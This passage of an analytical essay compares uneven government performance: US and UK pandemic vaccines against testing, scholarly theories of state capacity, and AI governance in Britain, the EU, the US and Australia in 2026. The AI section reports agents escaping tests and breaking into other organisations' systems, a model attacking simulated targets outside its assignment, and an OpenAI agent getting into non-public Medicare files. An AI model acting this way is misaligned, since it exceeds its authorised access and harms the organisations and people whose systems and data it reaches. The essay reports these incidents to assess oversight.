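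The vaccine effort also had a contamination accident. In March 2021, a Baltimore factory run by a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by contaminating them with material from the AstraZeneca vaccine, which it made on the same site. The CDC's laboratories had run a similar risk by making viral material and test ingredients together. The Baltimore accident barely slowed vaccination, because Pfizer and Moderna were making most of the country's doses elsewhere.

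Testing improved with methods like those of Operation Warp Speed. In April 2020, NIH launched Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx), with $1.5 billion from Congress. Companies and universities proposed new tests, experts examined the proposals in stages, and NIH funded the development and manufacturing of the best ones. In July, NIH awarded $249 million to seven companies. RADx also supported Ellume, whose test became the first that Americans could buy without a prescription and complete at home. The FDA authorised it on 15 December, four days after it authorised Pfizer's vaccine.

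RADx helped companies develop tests, but it did not guarantee that anyone would keep buying them. Demand fell in the spring of 2021, after most adults became eligible for vaccines, and manufacturers cut production. When the Omicron variant arrived that December, shops ran out of home tests. The government then ordered 500 million, and later doubled that, but most people received theirs after the wave had peaked.

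### Britain had much the same split

The United Kingdom set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham. Like Operation Warp Speed, it ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. The National Health Service (NHS) gave the first dose six days later and had vaccinated about 15 million people by mid-February.

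Britain also ran probably the most useful drug trial of the pandemic. The RECOVERY trial, led by Oxford University, began treating patients in NHS hospitals in March 2020. Doctors assigned patients to treatments at random and collected little information on each patient, so busy hospitals could take part. By 16 June, the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

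NHS Test and Trace was much less successful. The government launched it in May 2020 and budgeted £37 billion for it over two years. Despite its name, it depended heavily on private contractors and consultants. It eventually built enough laboratory capacity to run hundreds of thousands of tests a day. But many infected people and their contacts did not isolate, often because they could not afford to lose their pay. In March 2021, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence of how effective the programme had been.

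The UK COVID-19 Inquiry traced part of this weakness to the years before 2020. In its first report, in July 2024, it found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had neglected test, trace and isolate systems that it could expand in an emergency. In its second, in November 2025, it described the UK governments' response as "too little, too late" and estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

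Britain's similar record makes it less likely that a contaminated test kit or an unusual president explains why the United States delivered vaccines quickly and tests late. It doesn't show that governments generally find vaccines easier to deliver than tests, since South Korea and Taiwan tested early and vaccinated late.

### Competing explanations

Lindsey thinks weak state capacity was the rule in the American response and vaccines were the exception. In his account, the CDC had become an academic research agency, and the FDA feared approving a bad product more than delaying a good one. Both agencies kept their peacetime habits in an emergency, while Operation Warp Speed acted as if the country were at war. His best evidence is that the CDC had similar trouble with tests under three presidents. During the Zika outbreak of 2015–16, it replaced a test with a worse one and failed to supply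 a test to commercial laboratories. When mpox reached the United States in May 2022, the CDC sent all testing through its network of public laboratories until late June.

But Lindsey also says that Congress protected household incomes with trillions of dollars in emergency spending, and that officials led an astonishing change in public behaviour. So even by his account, vaccines were not the only exception. And if the government could switch to a wartime approach within months, it must already have had much of the ability it needed. Lindsey implies this when he argues that a similar programme for test kits could have supplied the whole country.

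Allen and Weyl put more blame on people's choices. In the spring of 2020, CDC analysts told them that they had wondered how many tests the country needed, but that none of their superiors had asked. On 27 April, the Trump administration and Joe Biden's campaign both published plans for far more testing. Allen and Weyl say the administration never made another significant public push for testing because it could not adopt an idea that its opponent had already endorsed. They have a stake in this account, since the administration had rejected their own plan. But Lindsey agrees that Trump spoke against widespread testing because it made the number of cases look bad. A vaccine before the November election, by contrast, would have helped him.

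Politics explains the testing delays after April better than it explains those in February. The scientists who made the faulty test kit were working around the clock, and nobody wanted it to fail.

The idea that governments buy better than they operate fits the American vaccines and tests, but it fits Britain less well. HHS bought its vaccines from companies but made its first test kits itself, and the supply of kits recovered quickly once contractors took over production. In Britain, however, Test and Trace bought much of its work from private companies, while the state's own health service ran the vaccination campaign and treated the patients in the RECOVERY trial. The American failures also included a contractor, Emergent.

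Slaoui and Perna came from outside the CDC and had unusual freedom to sign contracts, which surely helped Operation Warp Speed. Some people give the credit to a new team that could ignore the old agencies' rules, but Test and Trace was also a new organisation with an outsider in charge and an enormous budget. Warp Speed also relied on old agencies, because NIH had helped design Moderna's vaccine and the FDA decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to authorise.

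Perhaps vaccines were the easier task for the United States. The country has many of the world's leading biotechnology companies, and its government spends more on medical research than any other. A few companies could make vaccines for everybody, whereas mass testing needed thousands of laboratories and fifty state governments to work together every day. If so, the outcome surprised people only because they had misjudged the difficulty.

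Luck also contributed. The FDA had asked for vaccines that prevented at least half of symptomatic cases, and the first two prevented about 95%. If the new coronavirus had been as hard to vaccinate against as HIV, which still has no vaccine after four decades of research, Slaoui and Perna could have managed the programme just as well without producing a vaccine.

The timing also favoured vaccines. The CDC planned its test kit when the country had no confirmed case, so other departments had little reason to give up staff for it. By mid-May, more than 80,000 Americans had died and Congress would pay for almost anything. The government's growing alarm may therefore explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because NIH, which is in the same department as the CDC, was already moving very quickly on vaccines in January, while the CDC was planning its kit.

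The most important difference between the American efforts seems to be the number of alternatives. Contamination left laboratories waiting for weeks when the country had only one test, but it hardly affected vaccination when the country had several vaccines. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce also had alternatives. Alternatives do not explain everything, since Britain's Test and Trace could run plenty of tests and still failed to get people to isolate.

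### How much can one pair of cases show?

The contrast refutes the idea that competence carries over completely from one task to another, but it doesn't show how much carries over in general. Even if competence is a single factor, an institution will sometimes do better on a harder task than on an easier one, and we aren't certain which of these two tasks was harder. People also discuss this pair because the contrast is striking. The CDC's early advice on masks was about as poor as its testing, but that similarity gets little attention. A fair estimate would need pairs of tasks chosen before the results were known.

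Earlier outbreaks would have helped a forecaster in 2019 predict the late tests but not the quick vaccines. The response to Zika gave good reason to worry about the CDC's next test. The record on vaccines was also discouraging. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, manufacturers delivered far fewer doses by October than the government had promised, and most doses arrived after the outbreak had peaked.

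The success of 2020 did not last. Lindsey reports that when mpox arrived, the United States had let its stock of the newest suitable vaccine shrink to 2,400 doses. More than a million others were ready in Denmark, but the FDA did not inspect the plant that had filled them until the end of June, over a month after the first American case. The government was therefore slow to supply an existing vaccine, two years after it had helped to produce new ones in record time. The competence of 2020 seems to have belonged to one programme, much as it does in a pocket of effectiveness, rather than to American vaccine policy in general.

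### What became of the vaccine programme

The Biden administration moved Operation Warp Speed's work into the White House's COVID-19 team in early 2021, and the military's role ended later that year. In 2023, the administration started Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. In its last days in office, it awarded Moderna $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against influenza strains that might cause a pandemic, including bird flu.

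President Trump's second administration reversed much of this. In May 2025, HHS, now led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, cancelled Moderna's award. In August, it announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, managed by the same office that had funded Moderna in April 2020. Kennedy said the vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. His claim is reasonable for mild infections from newer variants, but the vaccines protect well against death. Lindsey cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines saved more than a million American lives in 2021 alone.

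The cancellations were not caused by any failure of Operation Warp Speed, which Trump still praises, and many of the scientists and factories remain. But anyone who expects the United States to repeat its 2020 performance now has to consider whether its government would want to use the same technology.

Testing has improved in some respects. The CDC wrote down how its laboratories should work in an emergency, and the FDA accepted its inspector general's recommendations. Even so, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) found that HHS still had no national strategy for testing in a pandemic and no permanent forum where it could plan with the laboratories and companies it would need.

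In December 2025, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund based in Norway, agreed to pay up to $54 million towards the final trial of the bird flu vaccine that HHS had stopped supporting.

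## What makes a government good at some tasks and bad at others?

The same government can do some jobs well and others badly. The United States landed two men on the moon in 1969, and for years afterwards Americans complained that a country able to do that should be able to fix the schools in its poorest districts. The economist Richard Nelson took up the complaint as a research question in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. Other scholars have since looked for explanations in what managers can observe, how many people a task needs, which agencies a country already has, and what its politicians want.

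### Knowledge

Nelson (2011) thinks human know-how has grown very unevenly. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* points out that medicine can now prevent or cure many diseases that once killed or crippled people, while there has been little progress in how we teach children.

Nelson traces much of the gap between what governments do well and what they do badly to how easily people can experiment. Engineers can run a rocket engine on a test stand and correct its faults before anyone flies. A drug that passes its trials will work in much the same way in any hospital. But a lesson that works for one teacher may fail for another, so reformers struggle to tell what caused a good result and find it even harder to copy. If Nelson is right, a government with excellent officials and plenty of money could still run mediocre schools, because nobody knows what the officials should do to improve them.

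As an extreme example, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) imagine in *Building State Capability* a society that believes the sun will rise only if somebody turns a crank during the night. Its crank-turning service might follow instructions perfectly every night, yet it would have no ability to raise the sun.

Officials also fail at things they know how to do, which Nelson's theory does not explain. Andrews and colleagues describe a study in rural Madhya Pradesh, India, in which researchers trained people to pose as patients with heart attack symptoms. A doctor should give such a patient aspirin and nitroglycerine, test the heart's electrical activity and refer the patient to a hospital. In public clinics, 58% of fully qualified doctors did none of these things. When the researchers sent the same kinds of patient to the same doctors' private practices, the doctors completed the recommended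 checklist 27% of the time, compared with less than 3% in the public clinics.

A government may also fail to get results from a method that worked in an experiment. In western Kenya, an experiment showed that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on contracts that the schools could refuse to renew. When Kenya extended the scheme nationwide, a charity ran it in some areas and the education ministry ran it in others. The charity got the same results as the original experiment, but the ministry's teachers had no effect on learning.

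Knowledge that anyone can look up cannot explain why one school system improves and its neighbours do not. Mississippi rose from 49th among American states in fourth-grade reading in 2013 to ninth in 2024, partly by training teachers in methods that researchers had recommended since at least 2000. It also makes some of its weakest readers repeat a year, which may inflate its scores.

### What managers can see

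In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| | Managers can observe the results | Managers can't observe the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production agency, such as a tax or pensions office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
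| **Managers can't observe the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or a police patrol |

The manager of a pensions office can see whether clerks process claims and whether pensioners get their money, so a lazy or dishonest clerk soon stands out. A head teacher can't sit in every classroom, and pupils' later success depends on their parents as well as their teachers. In peacetime, army officers can watch every drill but can't tell whether the drills would win a war. Once war begins, they can see who wins but often can't see what their own soldiers are doing.

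Managers who can see neither their staff's work nor its results tend to press staff on whatever they can count. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) argues that there is no real measure of a big-city police force's overall success, because crime rises and falls for many reasons outside police control. Cities therefore use substitutes such as response times and arrest rates, which may have nothing to do with how safe the streets are.

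Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, writes that Wilson and other pioneers of the field used categories in three ways, two of which were to sort agencies into groups and to deduce an agency's incentives and styles of work from its group. The deduction is riskier than the sorting. For example, every post office is a production agency by Wilson's criteria, but in the experiment with misaddressed letters, some countries returned all of the letters and others returned none. Visible work makes good management possible but does not guarantee it.

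What managers can see also depends partly on what they choose to measure. Wilson suggested that police forces try to make particular neighbourhoods safer and pay a resident to count drug dealers and aggressive beggars at set times before and after a change in tactics. According to Andrews and colleagues, Brazil's workplace safety agency spent years counting its inspectors' visits and citations without tracking whether workplaces had become safer.

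Measurement fails when the people who record the facts gain by falsifying them. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that nearly every factory was just below the legal limit. Many factories emitted two or three times what their auditors had reported, and many others emitted much less. The auditors apparently invented safe numbers because that was cheaper than visiting the plants. Another Indian programme used machines to record nurses' attendance. Official absences fell even though the nurses came to work less, because their supervisors excused far more of them from duty.

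### How many people, and how much judgement

Andrews and colleagues sort tasks into five types according to whether the task needs many people or only a few, whether those people must use their own judgement on the spot, whether they give citizens something or make citizens do something, and whether a known method exists.

| Type of task | Many people? | Judgement on the spot? | Example in health | Example in finance |
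|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaking and elite services | No | Varies | Requiring iodine in salt | Setting interest rates |
| Logistics | Yes | No | Vaccination | Payment systems |
| Delivering services | Yes | Yes | Treating patients | Making loans |
| Imposing obligations | Yes | Yes | Regulating private clinics | Regulating private lenders |
| "Wicked hard" tasks | Yes | Yes, without a known method | Persuading people to live healthily | Investing in new companies |

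How easily an agency can control its staff depends on how many it needs, how much their work varies from case to case, and whether they impose obligations on people. A few hundred specialists can watch one another and care what their peers think, so even a weak state may have a fine central bank or research university. An agency with hundreds of thousands of staff can't rely on this, but it can use rules instead if the work is simple enough. Rules suit vaccination because almost every child of a given age needs the same vaccines. They suit medical care less well because a doctor must treat chest pain differently from knee pain. Officials who impose obligations are harder to control because the people they deal with often want them to fail and may offer bribes.

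Private companies show a similar pattern. FedEx and UPS are huge and look much like the United States Postal Service, because delivering to an address requires little judgement. Dentists mostly work alone or with one or two partners, because a head office can't decide how to treat a particular tooth.

*Building State Capability* uses India as its main example of this uneven record. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, but it performs very poorly in basic education, health and policing. Two studies about ten years apart found that 26% and then 23% of its teachers were absent from school.

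But teacher attendance fits the classification poorly. It takes no judgement and anyone can check it, so it should be among the easier things for a large agency to enforce. Andrews and colleagues say the fault for absences may lie outside the agency. For example, politicians may hand out teaching jobs to reward their supporters, which makes it hard to dismiss anyone. Andrews and colleagues also put turning a bad organisation into a good one in the hardest category, even if the organisation only delivers post. Their classification is therefore a better guide to how hard a task is to manage than to whether a given country does it well.

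### What earlier governments built

In a 1982 article, Skocpol and Finegold compared two US programmes that began within five weeks of each other in 1933, under President Franklin Roosevelt. Both tried to raise prices during the Depression by limiting competition. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration paid farmers to produce less. The National Recovery Administration had each industry agree on a code that set wages, working hours and often prices.

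The farm programme belonged to the Department of Agriculture, which had its own economists and could call on advisers in most farming counties. Some of its experts had worked on plans to control production since the 1920s. That summer, the programme signed up about a million cotton growers, who ploughed up some 10 million acres of their crop. Farm incomes rose by roughly half between 1932 and 1935, although drought also pushed up prices.

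No existing department could run the industrial programme. The government had closed its wartime agency for managing industry soon after the First World War, and its staff had left. Hugh Johnson, a retired general, had to build a new agency in months, mostly with people from business. Trade associations largely wrote their own codes, more than 500 of them, and companies and unions then fought over what the codes meant. The Supreme Court struck down the programme in 1935, and Congress did not revive it. In January 1936 the Court also struck down the tax that paid for the farm programme, but Congress passed a substitute within two months.

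Skocpol and Finegold conclude that a government can intervene well where it already has an organisation with the right knowledge and staff. This is why Skocpol later wrote of "state capacities" in the plural.

The two programmes also differed in other ways. The farm programme paid farmers to cooperate, while the industrial programme mostly imposed restrictions on companies. A few standard crops are also much easier to control than the products of hundreds of industries. The farm programme worked far better for landowners than for the tenants who farmed much of the South's cotton, since many landlords kept most of the money and evicted families they no longer needed.

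Skocpol and Finegold's explanation also raises the question of how an agency becomes strong. Carpenter tried to answer it in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American agencies from the 1860s to the 1920s. At first, politicians used the Post Office mainly to reward their supporters with jobs. Its officials gradually won a reputation for doing things nobody else could do, such as sorting mail on moving trains and delivering it to remote farms. They also made allies among farmers, reformers and businesses in both parties. By the 1910s, the Post Office was running savings banks and carrying parcels, although bankers and private delivery companies had fought both plans. Politicians let it take on these services because they would have lost support by refusing such a popular agency.

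An agency that does well can thus earn the freedom to do better, and one that starts badly never gets that chance. This makes Carpenter's theory hard to test, because reputation and ability grow together and a historian can't easily tell which came first. Reputation can also make an agency timid. In the early 1960s, the Food and Drug Administration became famous because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. That fame may help explain the caution Lindsey saw in its handling of COVID-19 tests.

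### Can't or won't?

A government may do badly at some tasks because it doesn't much care about them. To allow for this, Hanson and Sigman exclude school enrolment and infant deaths, which other researchers use, from their measure of a state's administration. They draw on Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope (how many things it tries to do) and its strength (how well it can do them).

Fukuyama developed this distinction in *State-Building* (2004) partly to explain a mistake of the 1990s. International lenders had urged poor and formerly communist countries to shrink their states. They wanted governments to stop running factories, but many also became worse at running courts and police forces, which they needed as much as ever. The distinction is easy to abuse, however, because anyone who counts each failure as something the state never really tried to do will find that every state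 is strong.

To avoid that mistake, a forecaster needs independent evidence of whether a government is trying. New laws are weak evidence because they are easy to pass. Andrews and colleagues report that in two-thirds of the countries that shortened the legal process for construction permits, companies then waited as long as before or longer. Spending is better evidence. One Indian state spent more on its schools and improved every measure of buildings and supplies, yet lost a million pupils to fee-charging schools in less than ten years. The government evidently wanted better schools and could supply desks, but it couldn't provide the teaching parents wanted.

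Uneven treatment can show that a government has ability it isn't using. In countries where the law implied a wait of 200 to 300 days for a construction permit, a quarter of companies got theirs in about 15 days or less, while those with the longest waits took 165 days or more. Complicated buildings may explain some of the difference, but lack of skill probably isn't the only reason an office that issues some permits in two weeks takes months to issue others.

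Sudden alarm is another way to test whether a government lacks motivation or ability, because motives can change within days but building an agency usually takes years. If performance jumps as soon as leaders become frightened, the government probably had much of the ability already. South Korea's rapid vaccination in the second half of 2021, after a late start, fits this pattern. If leaders are frightened and spend freely but results barely change, the government probably lacked the ability.

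These tests work less well when the people involved want different things. The government of the Indian state of Karnataka installed fingerprint machines in health clinics and threatened to dock the leave of staff who were often absent. Doctors came to work no more often than before, and political objections and legal challenges prevented anyone from using the records to punish staff. The people who ordered the machines presumably wanted doctors to come to work. Whether the government was unwilling or unable to make them do so depends on whether "the government" means those people or everyone who could block the machines' use.

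### Williams's objection to "capacity"

Cases like Karnataka's clinics led Williams to object to treating an agency as one actor with a fixed ability. His best example is healthcare.gov, the website built to sell Americans health insurance under President Obama's reforms. The website was a top political priority, and the government had skilled staff and enough money to hire more. It still failed at its launch in October 2013, when only six people managed to enrol on the first day. Williams blames unrealistic deadlines, poor coordination and divided authority, which left contractors with inconsistent instructions. By early December, a repair team had the website working for most users.

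He adds that good staff in one office may achieve little if a task also depends on other offices. Suppose five offices each handle part of an application, and each independently gets its part right 80% of the time. The whole application then goes right only 33% of the time. Making one office perfect raises that to 41%, while improving all five to 95% raises it to 77%.

Williams also argues that organisations depend in large part on informal understandings between colleagues, which no rule book can transfer. Two agencies with the same rules, pay and legal powers may therefore perform very differently. Andrews and colleagues report that staff absence in Yemen's health clinics ranged from 8% to 83%, although all the clinics worked under the same policies. Task types, inherited agencies and national politics don't explain this variation, but differences in informal understandings could help explain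 it.

He thinks aid donors like the word "capacity" partly because they can use it to discuss reform without seeming to take sides in politics. It also leads them to treat every failure as a shortage of training. The doctors in Madhya Pradesh had plenty of training, and more would probably have done little for the patients in their public clinics.

Williams's advice to study actual performance is sound for explaining the past, but forecasters have to make guesses about hypothetical tasks, which he calls speculative. He writes that companies that perform well now tend to perform well later, but that beyond isolated case studies there is little evidence on whether a public agency's current performance predicts how well it will handle a new policy.

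### What this leaves for a general factor

Nelson, Wilson, and Andrews and colleagues mainly explain why some tasks are hard for every government. If they are right, pension offices should do fairly well and schools should disappoint in most countries. That pattern is compatible with a single competence factor, because in Rasch's model a harder task lowers every government's chance of success without changing which government is most likely to succeed.

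Skocpol, Finegold and Carpenter expect the order of countries to change from one field to another, because each country has built different agencies. The pandemic gives them some support. South Korea and Taiwan did better at testing, while the United States and Britain did better at vaccination, and this reversal can't be explained by one task being harder than the other. Differences in what the governments wanted can explain part of it, so the pandemic isn't a clean test.

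These theories also predict different patterns of improvement. If a government lacked only the will, its performance should improve within weeks of a scare. If it lacked an organisation, improvement should take years and might never spread to neighbouring countries. If the whole world lacked a method, many countries should improve soon after somebody discovers one. Wilson would expect an agency to improve once its managers found an honest way to measure its results.

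None of these scholars denies that some resources help with nearly every task. Hanson and Sigman note that their three kinds of capacity match the resources Skocpol lists: plentiful money, control of the country's territory, and loyal and skilled officials. Wealth is the most obvious example. After the American invasion, foreign governments expected Afghanistan to provide security, schools, health care and roads. Its tax base per person was a small fraction of what the United States had in 1900, when the American federal government did very little.

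Honesty among officials also helps with many tasks, but it can vary widely between agencies of the same state. In a survey of more than 1,000 Bolivian officials, respondents put the police in the city of Santa Cruz above 80 on an index of bribery and the national ombudsman near zero. Trust helps too, but mainly with tasks that need the public's cooperation, such as containing COVID-19.

A general factor should therefore affect some tasks more than others. The example of the five offices shows that a modest improvement in every office greatly improves performance on a task that passes through all of them. National competence should matter most for such tasks and for those that depend on many ordinary officials, such as teaching and policing. It should matter less for a small agency that can choose its own staff and protect itself from the rest of the government, as pockets of effectiveness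 do. This is a conjecture, but it fits India's record. If it is right, a forecaster should rely more on a country's general reputation when predicting the results of a school reform than those of a space mission.

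## How evenly have governments and AI companies handled AI so far?

Handling the risks of advanced AI also involves several tasks, which differ about as much as a space mission and a school reform do. Governments have to find out what AI models can do, write rules for the companies that build them, enforce those rules, respond to incidents, and agree on limits with rival states. The table sorts these tasks by the features that make other public tasks easy or hard. Its entries are rough judgements.

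| Task | Are the results visible? | Does anyone know how to do it? | Who must cooperate? | Can money buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what models can do | Mostly, as test scores | Partly | A testing institute and a few companies | Mostly, but not access to the models |
| Writing rules | The text is, but its effects are not | Partly | A government and its legislature | No |
| Enforcing rules | Slowly, through fines and court rulings | Yes, from other industries | A regulator, the courts and the companies | Partly |
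| Responding to incidents | Only if somebody notices the incident | Yes for ordinary hacking, less so for AI | The company, the victim and several agencies, often in different countries | Partly |
| Agreeing limits with rivals | Hardly, since a rival can train models in secret | No proven way to check compliance | At least the United States and China | No |

Measuring should be the easiest, because a small team of specialists can do most of it. Agreeing on limits should be the hardest. Writing rules is harder than it looks, because the rules may require something nobody yet knows how to do. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A legislature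 can order companies to keep such systems under control, but their engineers would still have to work out how.

### Britain

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test the most capable AI models, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

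AISI also tracks how quickly AI is getting better at hacking. It measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI at first found this length doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to under five months. In September, AISI published results from tests of OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, conducted before its release with some safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier model.

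Much of this is the result of funding. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that AISI would get another £120 million. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

But AISI can't make a company hand over a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explained that companies may therefore refuse to let AISI see a model before release, keep quiet about incidents, or release a model that AISI considers less safe than they do. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop a release, and called for a new law and a regulator separate from AISI.

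The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee later that month that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his responses, including a cabinet committee, more money and a plan for an international agreement. He asked AI companies to be transparent, and the only bill he mentioned concerns the cyber security of essential services. Labour has a large majority in the House of Commons, so the lack of a law looks more like hesitation than inability.

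Burnham was speaking days after a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. He said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not identified them. The government that runs AISI, perhaps the best AI testing institute in the world, could not keep all of its welfare ministry's services online. This is less surprising given that AISI employs a few hundred specialists, while the ministry runs computer systems for millions of people.

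### The European Union

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

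On 6 November the European Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by browsing websites and running programs.) The companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office and had done so. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

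The Commission's legal case may also be weak. Some lawyers say the Act covers only models already on the market, while most of the escapes happened during training or testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replies that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market. No court has yet ruled on this.

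The Commission had announced no fine for a general-purpose model by early December. Four months is too short to conclude much from that. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, since April 2023. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach but only three companies fined. The first fine, on the social network X, came in December 2025, more than two and a half years after supervision began.

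The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and this ban took effect on time on 2 December 2026. The Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta about such apps the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A ban on one kind of app needs much less technical detail than rules for every system that screens job applicants.

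### The United States

The United States has more power over frontier AI than Britain or the EU because most of the leading companies are based there, but the federal government has mostly decided not to use that power. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

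According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for examining frontier models before release, and six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September promising internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company "will aim" to review its compliance by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law.

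The administration may go further. A task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton said in October that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) adds that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force will consider whether companies should have to report breaches to the government. Democrats in Congress object that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards.

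Some states have regulated AI without the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under its existing powers.

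Since the federal government has hardly tried to regulate frontier AI, its record doesn't show whether it could. The evidence is better on how well federal agencies carry out smaller AI duties. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023) examined two executive orders and an act of Congress from 2019 and 2020 that gave agencies duties such as publishing lists of the AI systems they used. They looked for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements and could confirm fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half of the agencies they checked, including some that were clearly using AI, had published no list.

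Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so actual compliance was probably higher. But publishing was often the requirement, and a list of software is not hard to produce. In December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 large agencies had reported AI uses, but only five had given full information about each one. The White House budget office was more than two years late with the guidance Congress had told it to write for agencies.

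A second GAO audit, published in September 2024, was much more favourable. It found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which were due within about five months. Many of these tasks were simple, such as setting up a council or naming an official, but the White House was also watching this order closely, so the earlier failures seem to have come at least partly from low priority. Neither audit shows whether the government could judge a company's claim that a dangerous model is safe.

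### Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into non-public files behind an old data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Australian government heard about it in September. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says that OpenAI sent the notice to a low-level public inbox and that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

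The government then planned its response quickly, completing a review and accepting all 18 recommendations by 10 November. It intends to set up a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies would also have to disclose incidents rapidly and keep their systems secure during development, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If Parliament agrees, Australia's law will cover development, the stage at which most of the 2026 escapes happened and which the EU's law may not cover.

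These are still plans, and the bill is not due until 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well its agencies performed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

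The Australian case shows how much a response depends on ordinary administration. Better AI testing alone would not have closed the old portal or made sure that somebody read the inbox. The Department of Home Affairs has since ordered a search for similar weaknesses across the government, due by March 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

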